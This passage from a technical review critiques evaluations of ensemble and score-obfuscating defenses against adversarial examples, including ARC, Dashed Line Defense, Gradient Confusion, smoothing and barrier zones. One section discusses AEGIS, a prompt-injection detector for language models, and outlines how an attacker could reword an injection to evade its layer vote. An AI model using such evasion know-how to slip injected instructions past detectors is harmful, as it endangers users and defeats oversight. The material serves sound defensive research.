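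For linear classifiers, Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that this version of PGD can miss an adversarial perturbation even when one exists. Their alternative, ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), handles the members one at a time:

1. Order the members by how often the ensemble picks them.
2. For the first member, use its gradients to estimate the nearest boundary with a wrong class and the direction toward it.
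3. Add that direction to the perturbation so far, with enough weight to fool this member if its boundary is within reach. Then rescale the result to the step size and project it back into the budget.
4. Calculate the ensemble's expected accuracy, which is the total probability of picking a member that is still right. Discard the change if this has risen.
5. Do the same for the remaining members, then repeat the whole procedure from the new image.

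In the two-number example, ARC fools one member and never returns the useless diagonal perturbation. For linear classifiers, if all members classify the original input correctly and some perturbation lowers the expected accuracy, ARC always finds one that does, though it may not find the best one.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a single adversarially trained network kept 45.7% accuracy under PGD. An ensemble that picks one of two networks at random kept 61.1% under PGD on the average loss, but 40.7% under ARC. Ten random restarts made PGD slightly weaker. With all five network designs that Dbouk and Shanbhag tried, the pair was more accurate than the single network under PGD and less accurate under ARC. When they varied how often the ensemble picked its first member, accuracy under ARC was highest at 100%, so using the second member only lowered it. The accuracy of a random ensemble of three DVERGE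 networks fell from 43.4% to 14.9%.

ARC uses gradients, so these results concern a failed gradient attack. They also matter for query attacks, because they show that an attack can remove the noise and still fail if it optimizes the wrong quantity.

### Regions without a signal

An attacker can reduce noise by repeating a query, but in a flat region every repetition returns the same answer. In the three-member example, an attacker who made independent random changes to thousands of color values could send any practical number of queries and see a 3–0 vote every time. Changing many values together can move the input out of the flat region. Label-only attacks avoid the region, but they can miss small pockets of adversarial inputs.

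Scores that look continuous can be flat too. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) suspect that this happens with random logit scaling, a defense that multiplies all logits by a random number between 0.5 and 10. With two classes, a logit margin of 2 and a factor of 10, the wrong class gets a probability of e⁻²⁰, or about 0.000000002. The difference between the two probabilities then rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit numbers. It still rounds to 1 if a change to the image lowers the logit margin to 1.9, so the attacker can't see that the change helped.

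In this case the attacker can recover the signal by comparing the log probabilities, whose difference falls from 20 to 19. The random factor would still add noise, and the method fails if the service rounds its probabilities to a few decimal places.

### Attacks that run out of queries

An attack can fail for lack of queries even on a network with no defense. Boytsov and colleagues ran ten steps of PGD with finite differences on an undefended vision transformer, using ImageNet photographs and a perturbation budget of 4/255. The network kept 60% accuracy under this attack, 18% under Square and 0% under ordinary PGD. If the network had been part of a proposed defense, the 60% would have looked like robustness.

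Running the same attack with the same settings on an undefended network is a useful control. If the attack cannot break that network, its failure against a defense is only weak evidence that the defense is robust.

### What the query attacks on REGroup tested

An evaluation can include query attacks and still not test the defense, as happened with REGroup, which combines rankings from a network's layers with a Borda count. To try to rule out gradient masking, Tiwari and colleagues reported the following results for three attacks that use no gradient.

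| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| SPSA | 71 | 58 |
| Boundary Attack | 50 | 50 |
| Spatial (small shifts and rotations) | 36 | 30 |

*REGroup's accuracy in percent on the attacked images.*

Tiwari and colleagues concluded from these results and the gradient attacks that REGroup does not mask gradients. But the table captions indicate that the attacks targeted the original network, with its ordinary softmax output. The evaluation includes only images on which an attack succeeded, and their softmax accuracy is 0% in every row. REGroup then classified the finished images. Their released demonstration code works the same way, loading a file of ready-made PGD images.

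This is a transfer test. It measures how often REGroup corrects images that fool the original network, which matters if the attacker does not know about REGroup. It also gives upper bounds on robust accuracy for those images. It can't show whether REGroup masks gradients, because SPSA and the Boundary Attack queried only the original network, whose gradient was not blocked.

The attacks were also run at a small scale. The Boundary Attack ran for 500 iterations, whereas on ResNet-50 it had needed an average of 1.2 million queries to converge. SPSA used a batch size of 64, compared with the 8,192 random vectors per step that Uesato and colleagues used. If the batch size is the number of random vectors, the estimated gradient for a 224 × 224 pixel image has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with the true gradient, compared with 0.23 for 8,192 vectors. SPSA fooled even the undefended VGG-19 on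 only 5,789 of 10,000 images.

Stronger transfer examples reduced REGroup's accuracy further. Tiwari and colleagues measured 48% accuracy on ordinary PGD images and 21% on PGD images that the original ResNet-50 misclassified with at least 90% confidence. Part of the drop may come from larger perturbations, because the team did not hold the high-confidence images to the same budget.

A proper query test would run HopSkipJump or RayS on REGroup's own labels until the perturbations stop shrinking. An attacker with full access has an easier route, because each layer ranks the classes by how far the image's responses are from a stored distribution for each class. These distances have usable gradients even though the ranks do not. The attacker could add up the distances instead of the ranks, run PGD on the sum and test the resulting images on the real REGroup. No attack of either kind appears to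 have been published, so REGroup's robustness remains untested.

### Defenses that mislead queries on purpose

Some defenses keep a network's labels and change only the scores it returns, so that score-based attacks search in the wrong direction. An early example is Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), which Chen, Huang and colleagues published in 2022. Its linear version divides the margins into intervals of length 6 and reverses the order within each one. An attacker who lowers the real margin from 5 to 4 therefore sees the returned margin rise from 1 to 2.

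*Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) broke AAA by letting Square switch direction. If the search stalls for a while, it starts selecting for higher margins, and later it switches back. With the linear version of AAA, the accuracy of RegNet-Y, an ImageNet network, fell from 79.9% to 17.5%. With a wavy version designed to withstand such reversals, accuracy fell from 61.7% to 41.5%.

Their own Dashed Line Defense, from February 2026, tries to mislead the search in both directions. Let τ be the interval length and r the distance of the real margin above the bottom of its interval. The defense replaces r by one of two values:

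- hτ + (1 − h)r on the upper branch, which falls as the real margin falls
- hτ − hr on the lower branch, which rises as the real margin falls

The defense switches between the branches in narrow bands. With the published settings, τ = 6 and h = 0.3, a real margin of 5.1 becomes 5.37 and a real margin of 5.0 becomes 0.30. Square therefore accepts an image with a real margin of 5.0 as a large improvement over one at 5.1. Images with real margins of 4, 3 and 1 then show margins of 0.60, 3.90 and 2.50, so Square rejects them all and gets stuck.

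Fu and colleagues prove a bound for a version that picks the branch at random. If the real margin starts at τ or more and no step changes it by more than c, a search that keeps only apparent improvements succeeds with probability at most p^⌊(τ − c)/c⌋, even with unlimited queries, where p is the probability of the upper branch. For p = 0.5, τ = 6 and c = 0.5, the bound is 0.05%. The bound applies only to that search rule, so they also tested Square with reversals, with random exploration and with simulated annealing, which accepts worse images often at first and rarely later. Annealing was the most successful of these against their defense.

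| Network | No defense, ordinary Square | No defense, annealing | Dashed Line, ordinary Square | Dashed Line, annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 1.6 | 58.1 | 72.3 | 60.9 |
| RegNet-Y | 3.1 | 61.5 | 76.4 | 66.3 |
| MaxViT-T | 15.1 | 78.0 | 91.0 | 81.4 |

*Accuracy in percent on ImageNet images that the networks classify correctly; budget 0.05, at most 2,500 queries.*

The second column is the control, and it undermines the results in the last column. Annealing left WideResNet-50 with 58.1% accuracy without any defense, only 2.8 points less than with the defense. The strongest adaptive attack in the evaluation was therefore too weak to reveal how fragile the networks were.

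A better adaptive attack follows from the formulas. The lower branch returns values up to hτ, or 1.8, and the upper branch returns values from 1.8 upward. An attacker who knows τ and h can therefore tell which branch produced an answer and calculate the real margin. For a returned value of 0.30, r is (1.8 − 0.30)/0.3 = 5.0. This works in every interval and for the random version, and it restores the margins Square would have received without the defense. Fu and colleagues did not test this attack. An attacker who does not know the settings would first have to estimate them from queries.

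Gradient Confusion, which Javeri and colleagues published in October 2026, is harder to reverse because it calculates a new change to the probabilities for every image. Let f be the real margin in probabilities and f̃ the margin the attacker sees. The defense uses the network's own derivatives to look for probabilities that minimize ∇f · ∇f̃, so that the visible slope points away from the real one. It limits the total change in the probabilities and keeps the top class the same. Because the change is not random, repeating a query does not help the attacker.

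With at most 1,000 queries per image and a perturbation budget of 0.05, Square's success rate on a CIFAR-10 network fell from 99.4% to 30.7%. On ViT-B/16, an ImageNet transformer, it fell from 97.9% to 33.8%.

It is less clear how completely the defense hides the way to an adversarial example. Javeri and colleagues prove that for very small random steps, the attacker misjudges a step with probability at least θ/π, where θ is the angle between the real and visible slopes. On ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle was about 25 to 28 degrees, which corresponds to 15% wrong decisions. The visible slope still led partly downhill, which would suggest a slower attack, but the Square attacks that succeeded took only 11 queries on average and the rest failed after 1,000. The search may have become stuck on the altered scores.

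The adaptive tests do not settle whether the defense is robust, because both attacks did worse than the ordinary Square attack, which succeeded on 33.8% of images on ViT-B/16. One averaged ten answers to the same query, which wastes nine queries when the defense is deterministic, and succeeded on 24.0%. The other reversed direction when progress stalled and succeeded on 30.1%.

Both papers limit their claims to attackers who use scores. Neither evaluates its defense against an attacker with full access or a label-only attack. Fu and colleagues write that against label-only attacks their defense "neither helps nor harms", since it leaves every label unchanged. Gradient Confusion also keeps the labels. Robust accuracy depends only on labels, so both defenses have exactly the same robust accuracy as the network underneath. An attacker with full access can ignore the altered scores and run PGD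 on that network.

Even an outside attacker can ignore these defenses. Using only labels, RayS fooled an undefended ImageNet network on almost every image at the same budget of 0.05. Adding either defense would not have changed the labels RayS received.

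## When voting or taking a median adds real robustness

A defense that alters only the returned scores leaves robust accuracy unchanged. A vote changes the labels, so it can remove adversarial examples that fool a single member, or create new ones. The outcome depends on which inputs each member gets wrong.

### The median radius

For a given image, let the radius rₘ of member m be the size of the smallest perturbation that fools it. Suppose the number of members M is odd. A perturbation smaller than the median radius can fool only members whose own radius is smaller than the median, and there are at most (M − 1)/2 of those. More than half of the members are then right, so the vote is right too. The radius R of the vote therefore satisfies

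R ≥ median(r₁, …, r_M).

This holds for any number of classes. With two classes it is also possible to state exactly where the vote is wrong. If E_A, E_B and E_C are the sets of inputs that fool members A, B and C, a vote of the three is wrong on

(E_A ∩ E_B) ∪ (E_A ∩ E_C) ∪ (E_B ∩ E_C).

In the example of three members on a line, A is wrong above 0.2, B above 0.6 and C below −1. Their radii are 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, so the vote's radius is at least 0.6. It is exactly 0.6, because A is also wrong where B starts to fail.

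The vote is more robust if the members err on different inputs. If A were wrong below −0.2 instead of above 0.2, the three members' radii would not change, but no two members would be wrong together until x fell below −1, so the vote's radius would be 1.0. If A were wrong only between −0.9 and −0.2, no input would fool two members, and the vote would have no adversarial examples even though every member has some.

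On this image, the original vote is less robust than member C alone. A vote is useful when the most robust member differs from image to image. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with 100 images and three members, each robust on 50 of them. If 75 of the images each have two robust members, the vote is robust on all 75. But if all three members are robust on the same 25 images and each of the other 75 has only one robust member, the bound guarantees robustness on only 25.

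With two classes, the bound also holds for a median of the members' margins, which is negative exactly when the majority is wrong. It can fail when the ensemble instead takes the median of each class's raw logits. Suppose three members give logits of 10, 2 and 0 to the correct class, and 9, 1 and 5 to the wrong class. Two members are right, but the medians are 2 and 5, so the ensemble is wrong. CrossMax avoids this by subtracting each member's highest logit from all of that member's logits before taking the median.

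### A vote over adversarially trained networks

The median radius is of little use if every member has a tiny radius, as ordinary networks do. Devvrit and colleagues therefore took votes among adversarially trained networks. Their main ensemble had three members, one trained with PGD, as Mądry and colleagues proposed, one with TRADES and one with MART. The TRADES loss balances accuracy on clean images against robustness, and MART modifies this loss to account for whether the network classifies each training image correctly.

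To test whether different training leads to different errors, they attacked the two networks in each pair separately and compared the directions of the perturbations. The average cosine between perturbations was 0.49 for two TRADES networks and 0.20 for a TRADES and a PGD network. It was only 0.24 for two PGD networks, so separate training runs with the same loss can also produce quite different errors.

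An attack on the summed logits often fools just one member, so Devvrit and colleagues designed one that targets a single member at each step:

1. Run all the members, and stop if the vote is already wrong.
2. Among the members that are still right, find the one that gives the correct class the lowest probability.
3. Take one small gradient step against that member.
4. Repeat until the vote is wrong or the steps run out.

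In the three-member example, this attack first moves right to fool A. Once A is wrong, B has the smaller margin of the two remaining members, so the attack keeps moving right and fools the vote just above 0.6. Each step uses an ordinary member's gradient, so the flat vote does not stop the attack.

Another of their attacks lowers the sum of the members' margins. Fooling two of three members is enough, so they also ran this attack on each pair. The table compares these attacks with RayS, which uses only the ensemble's labels.

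| Attack | Three TRADES | Two TRADES, one PGD | PGD, MART, TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack on summed logits | 58.9 | 65.0 | 65.2 |
| RayS | 62.6 | 61.6 | 62.6 |
| Summed margins of two members | 58.3 | 58.8 | 60.6 |
| FAB on the weakest member | 56.6 | 57.5 | 59.0 |
| Brendel and Bethge's attack on the weakest member | 56.9 | 57.6 | 58.7 |
| AutoAttack on the weakest member | 54.9 | 56.0 | 57.3 |

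*CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent; ε = 0.03. "Weakest" means the weakest member that is still right.*

Under AutoAttack, the MART network alone had 54.9% accuracy, the TRADES network 54.1% and the PGD network 46.9%. A vote of all three was about 2.5 percentage points more accurate than MART alone. A vote of three TRADES networks gained less than one point over a single one. Replacing one of them with the PGD network raised the vote's accuracy by another point, even though the PGD network was seven points less robust. This supports the idea that members with different errors help, although the differences are small.

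Against the mixed trio, RayS did better than AutoAttack run on the summed logits. RayS uses only labels and so has less information, which suggests that the summed logits were a misleading surrogate. Against three TRADES networks, whose logits are more alike, AutoAttack did better. The choice of surrogate mattered even more for FAB. In an earlier run against the mixed trio, FAB left 77% accuracy when it attacked the summed logits and 60% when it attacked the weakest member.

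Devvrit and colleagues included RayS to show that the vote's robustness did not come from gradient masking. RayS left accuracy five points higher than the best gradient attack did. That is reassuring about masking, but an evaluator who compared the RayS result with the best member's accuracy under AutoAttack would have estimated a gain of almost eight points instead of 2.5. Under RayS, there was also no difference between three TRADES networks and the mixed trio. Each RayS result came from about 2,500 images and has a standard error of about one point, which is precise enough to expose the bad surrogate but not to measure the small benefit of mixing members.

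The 57.3% is only an upper bound. Devvrit and colleagues used just the two APGD attacks from AutoAttack, with extra restarts. They dropped FAB and Square because these fooled the classifier on only one additional image in a sample of 1,000. They also reported accuracy separately for each attack, or each pair of members. Counting an image as lost if any attack succeeded would give a lower figure.

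They then tried all 35 trios from a pool of seven defenses. The best trio had 59.8% accuracy, compared with 57.6% for the best single network, TRADES-AWP. Without TRADES-AWP in the pool, the best trio had 59.2% and the best single network had 54.9%. So voting helped more when the members were about equally robust.

Attacking every trio takes a lot of computation, so Devvrit and colleagues also proposed attacking individual networks and counting how many of the resulting images at least two members of a trio classify correctly. This shortcut's ranking of the trios had a Kendall correlation of about 0.5 with the measured ranking, so it put roughly three quarters of all pairs of trios in the right order.

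Later evidence on voting is less favorable. Yu and colleagues' attack, MORA, reduced the accuracy of one voting ensemble of adversarially trained networks 1.7 points further than AutoAttack did. A similar drop would remove most of the 2.5-point gain from voting in Devvrit and colleagues' main trio, unless a stronger attack also lowered the accuracy of the single networks.

### Members that share fewer layers

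Ensembles that use error-correcting codes give a more direct test of whether separate errors help. In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) revisited Verma and Swami's ensemble, whose accuracy Tramèr and colleagues had reduced to below 5%. That ensemble's members shared most of their layers in groups of four. Philippon and Gagné compared this arrangement with making each member a separate network.

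Each member outputs one digit of a class's codeword. Any two codewords differ in at least eight places, so an attacker has to fool at least four of the 16 members. The ensemble sums the members' continuous outputs rather than their thresholded digits, so PGD has a gradient to follow.

| 16-member ensemble | No attack | Strongest ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks, summed probabilities | 90.9 | 0.0 |
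| Codes, layers shared by four members | 88.5 | 1.4 |
| Codes, layers shared by two members | 87.5 | 7.1 |
| Codes, separate networks | 85.8 | 26.4 |

*CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent; ε = 0.031; no adversarial training.*

Separate networks may have helped because successful attacks changed fewer digits. When members shared layers, these attacks most often changed eight digits, enough to turn one class's codeword into another's. With separate networks, they often changed only about the four they needed. Longer codes tolerate more errors but did not improve the result, and 64 separate members kept 23.6%. Philippon and Gagné think this is because it is harder to give so many members clearly different tasks.

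The 26.4% would be a large gain for an ensemble without adversarial training, but the evidence for it is limited. The evaluation included no query attacks, and its main check for gradient masking was that accuracy fell to about zero at a perturbation budget of 0.08. Pang and colleagues' ensemble appeared to keep 48% accuracy until better attacks reduced it to zero. Adversarial training raised the ensemble with separate members to 44.2% when each member trained on perturbations made against it alone, and to 36.4% when all members trained on perturbations made against the whole ensemble. Mądry and colleagues' single network kept 44.0% under AutoAttack, so the 16 smaller networks together did no better.

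### Votes and medians that carry a proof

All the robust accuracies above are upper bounds because they come from attacks. A vote can also have a proven lower bound on its robust accuracy. In randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter described in 2019, a single network classifies many noisy copies of an image, and the most common label becomes the prediction. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the same kind that query attacks use to smooth a function.

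Let p be the probability that the network assigns a noisy copy to class c. If the attacker moves the image by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The worst case is a network that returns c only on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, so that the cloud moves straight out of the region for c. In that case p falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t. Class c keeps more than half of the votes as long as

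‖δ‖₂ < σ Φ⁻¹(p).

For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the proven radius is 0.58. The proof applies to any network, including one whose output is flat or jumps, or whose gradient is masked. If the bound holds, no attack within that radius can succeed, whether it uses gradients, queries or anything else.

The defender has to estimate p from a limited number of votes, which also limits the radius. If all 100 noisy copies get the same label, p is at least 0.933 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is 1.5σ. With 100,000 copies that all get the same label, the radius is 3.8σ.

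The bound is also much weaker for ℓ∞ attacks. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, three times the radius of 0.58. With p = 0.99, a radius that large would require noise with a standard deviation of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would obscure most of the picture.

Median smoothing extends the argument to numerical outputs, such as a margin, by taking the median output over the noisy copies. For any threshold t, the vote argument limits how much an attack can change the share of outputs below t. If the attacker moves the image by at most ρ, the new median therefore lies between the Φ(−ρ/σ) and Φ(ρ/σ) quantiles of the original outputs. For ρ = σ/2, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. If the margin is positive at the 31st percentile, the median margin stays positive under every attack up to this size. A mean has no such guarantee unless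 the outputs are bounded, since a few extreme values can move it arbitrarily far.

These proofs require many noisy copies of each image, so they do not cover a vote of three fixed networks on a single copy. To use randomized smoothing on an ensemble, the defender has to run its members on all the noisy copies.

### When combining certificates fails

If the members have their own robustness proofs, the ensemble may be able to combine them. Each member has a certifier, a program that reports whether it can prove that the member's label stays the same under every perturbation within the budget. A cascading ensemble runs its members in a fixed order, returns the label of the first one with a certificate, and treats that certificate as valid for the whole ensemble.

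Mangal and colleagues showed that certifying a cascade this way is unsound, even if every member's certificate is correct. Suppose the budget is 0.5. Member 1 returns the wrong class for every x above −0.3, and member 2 is right everywhere. At x = 0, member 1 is only 0.3 from its boundary and has no certificate, so the cascade returns member 2's correct label and certifies it as robust. At x = 0.3, member 1 is 0.6 from its boundary, so it has a valid certificate for the wrong class, and the cascade returns that class. Moving x by 0.3 therefore changes the cascade's label, although the label at x = 0 was certified against changes of up to 0.5.

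The flaw also affected real networks. Mangal and colleagues attacked cascades that Wong and colleagues had trained in 2018 for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They found adversarial examples for up to 88% of the images that a cascade had classified correctly and certified as robust. One cascade had a certified accuracy of 97% but an accuracy of 11% under attack. Almost every cascade's accuracy under attack was lower than the proven accuracy of its best member.

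A vote can soundly combine its members' certificates. No perturbation within the budget can change a certified member's vote, but in the worst case every uncertified member switches to the strongest rival class. The ensemble is certifiably robust if the winning class has more certified votes than any rival would have with its own certified votes and all the uncertified ones. With three equally weighted members, two certified members that agree are enough. This is the median-radius bound with each member's proven radius in place of its true radius.

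Mangal and colleagues proved that the rule is sound but left training suitable members to future work. The increase from 50% to 75% in their example is therefore a theoretical possibility, not a measured result.

### A vote over the layers of a language model

*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar bound to AEGIS, a detector of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that a language model will read. At several of the model's layers, AEGIS computes a score from the hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the text at that layer. In the hard-voting version, a layer votes to flag the text if its score reaches a threshold bₗ, and AEGIS flags the text if at least Γ layers vote to flag it.

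For harmless text with score Sₗ at layer l, a change to the hidden state must be at least bₗ − Sₗ long to make that layer raise a false alarm. AEGIS needs Γ alarms to flag the text, so it won't flag it under any change shorter than the Γ-th smallest of these distances. With three layers and Γ = 2, this is again the median radius. Chen and colleagues state that the ensemble's radius equals this value, but they prove only that it is at least as large. It could be larger because a single change may not be able to cross two layers' boundaries at the minimum distance for each.

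The guarantee assumes that someone adds the same vector directly to the hidden state at every layer. A real attacker changes the text instead, and Chen and colleagues give no limit on how far a change of wording can move the hidden states, so the guarantee does not cover attacks on the input. It also covers only false alarms on harmless text, not attempts to hide a malicious instruction. It applies to hard voting, whereas AEGIS adds up the layers' scores by default.

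Their bound on false alarms is also weak for small ensembles. If each layer gives a false alarm on at most a share β of harmless texts, independently of the others, the rate for L layers is at most

exp(−2L(Γ/L − β)²).

For β = 0.1, L = 3 and Γ = 2, this is 15%, higher than a single layer's rate of 10%. If the layers were independent, the exact rate would be 2.8%, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that layers of the same model may not be independent.

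In experiments with the language model Qwen3-4B, AEGIS missed at most 0.2% of the injections in each of eight kinds of attack. It flagged 2.9% of harmless texts according to the results table, or 0.29% according to the paper's text. The higher figure fits the reported accuracy of about 98.5%. None of the eight attacks targeted AEGIS itself. An attacker with access to the model could search for wording that lowers the sum of the layers' scores while keeping the malicious instruction. That sum has an ordinary gradient with respect to the hidden states, so the vote over layers would not hide which direction lowers it.

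### Barrier zones

A higher agreement threshold makes it harder to force a wrong class but easier to prevent the correct answer. Suppose an ensemble of M members returns a class only if κ of them, more than half, vote for it. A wrong class needs κ members to be wrong together, so the perturbation must be at least as large as the κ-th smallest radius. The correct answer is safe only up to the (M − κ + 1)-th smallest radius. In the three-member example, a majority vote gives a bound of 0.6 for both. Requiring unanimity raises the bound for a wrong class to 1.0 but lowers the bound for the correct answer to 0.2.

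The unanimous ensemble of Mahmood and colleagues has buffer zones, which later papers call barrier zones, and each member applies its own secret image transformation. They found that using different network designs without such transformations gave no security. A single network can also have a buffer zone if it returns the null label whenever its confidence is below a threshold, but this gave limited protection on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, even at a threshold of 0.99.

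To weigh the cost against the benefit, they calculate the total loss in accuracy under attack as

δ = γ + (p − γ)α,

where p is the accuracy of the undefended network on clean images, γ is the accuracy the defense gives up on them, and α is the attacker's success rate on the images the defense gets right. Their four-member ensemble had γ = 12% and α = 14%, and their eight-member ensemble had γ = 17% and α = 7%. If p is 93%, δ is about 23 points for four members and 22 for eight. Almost all of the extra security therefore went to paying for the lower clean accuracy.

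*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2021) made a larger comparison, testing nine defenses against attackers who train a surrogate on the defense's own labels. The eight-member unanimous ensemble did much better than most of the others. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 0.05, the share of attacks it resisted was 67 percentage points higher than an undefended network's. On Fashion-MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, it was 81 points higher. The ensemble lost 17 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 16 on Fashion-MNIST. The ensemble of Pang and colleagues did slightly worse than no defense on CIFAR-10.

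Part of this improvement may come from how the attacker trained the surrogate. The surrogate has no null class, so the attacker discards every training image that the ensemble refuses to classify. Training on the defense's labels instead of the original ones raised the attack's success rate by at least 20 points against several other defenses, but it did not help against the eight-member ensemble. An attacker who has access to the member models doesn't need a surrogate and could run PGD on all of them, targeting the same wrong class.

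Neither of these studies tested query attacks on the ensemble. The first left out label-only attacks because they need too many queries. The second left out all query attacks because they do poorly against randomized defenses, but this reason doesn't apply to barrier zones, whose transformations are fixed. *Besting the Black-Box* (2022) tested boundary attacks and reports over 85% robust accuracy on both datasets. The CIFAR-10 figure probably counts null labels as successes for the defense, since requiring unanimity had already reduced clean accuracy to well below 85% in the earlier tests.

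Loss of clean accuracy is less of a problem on easier tasks. Acharya and colleagues lost none when they classified ballot bubbles with two models that had to agree: CaiT, an image transformer, and a spiking version of the network ResNet20. Acharya and colleagues also tested eight ensembles of two to six models against the label-only attack ADBA, and reported 100% accuracy for all eight at perturbation budgets of 8/255 and 16/255.

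These results show that adversarial examples for one member rarely fooled the others. They are weaker evidence about attacks on the ensemble itself, because Acharya and colleagues appear to have run ADBA on individual members and then tested the resulting images on the ensemble. At 8/255, ADBA reduced CaiT's accuracy to 50.0% and the spiking network's to 57.8%, and none of the images made against one fooled the other. An ensemble that required these two to agree would therefore never return a wrong class on these images, but it would return the null label on 42% to 50% of them.

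Acharya and colleagues do not report how many images the ensembles refused. Refusals matter because someone would have to check those ballots by hand, and an attacker who only wanted to disrupt the count could cause many refusals. Their tests with printed and scanned ballots add little evidence about ensemble voting, because printing destroys much of the perturbation. The spiking network on its own misclassified only 0.8% of the printed images made against CaiT at 16/255. A more informative test would run ADBA or RayS on the ensemble's output, once counting the null label as a success for the attacker and once as a failure.
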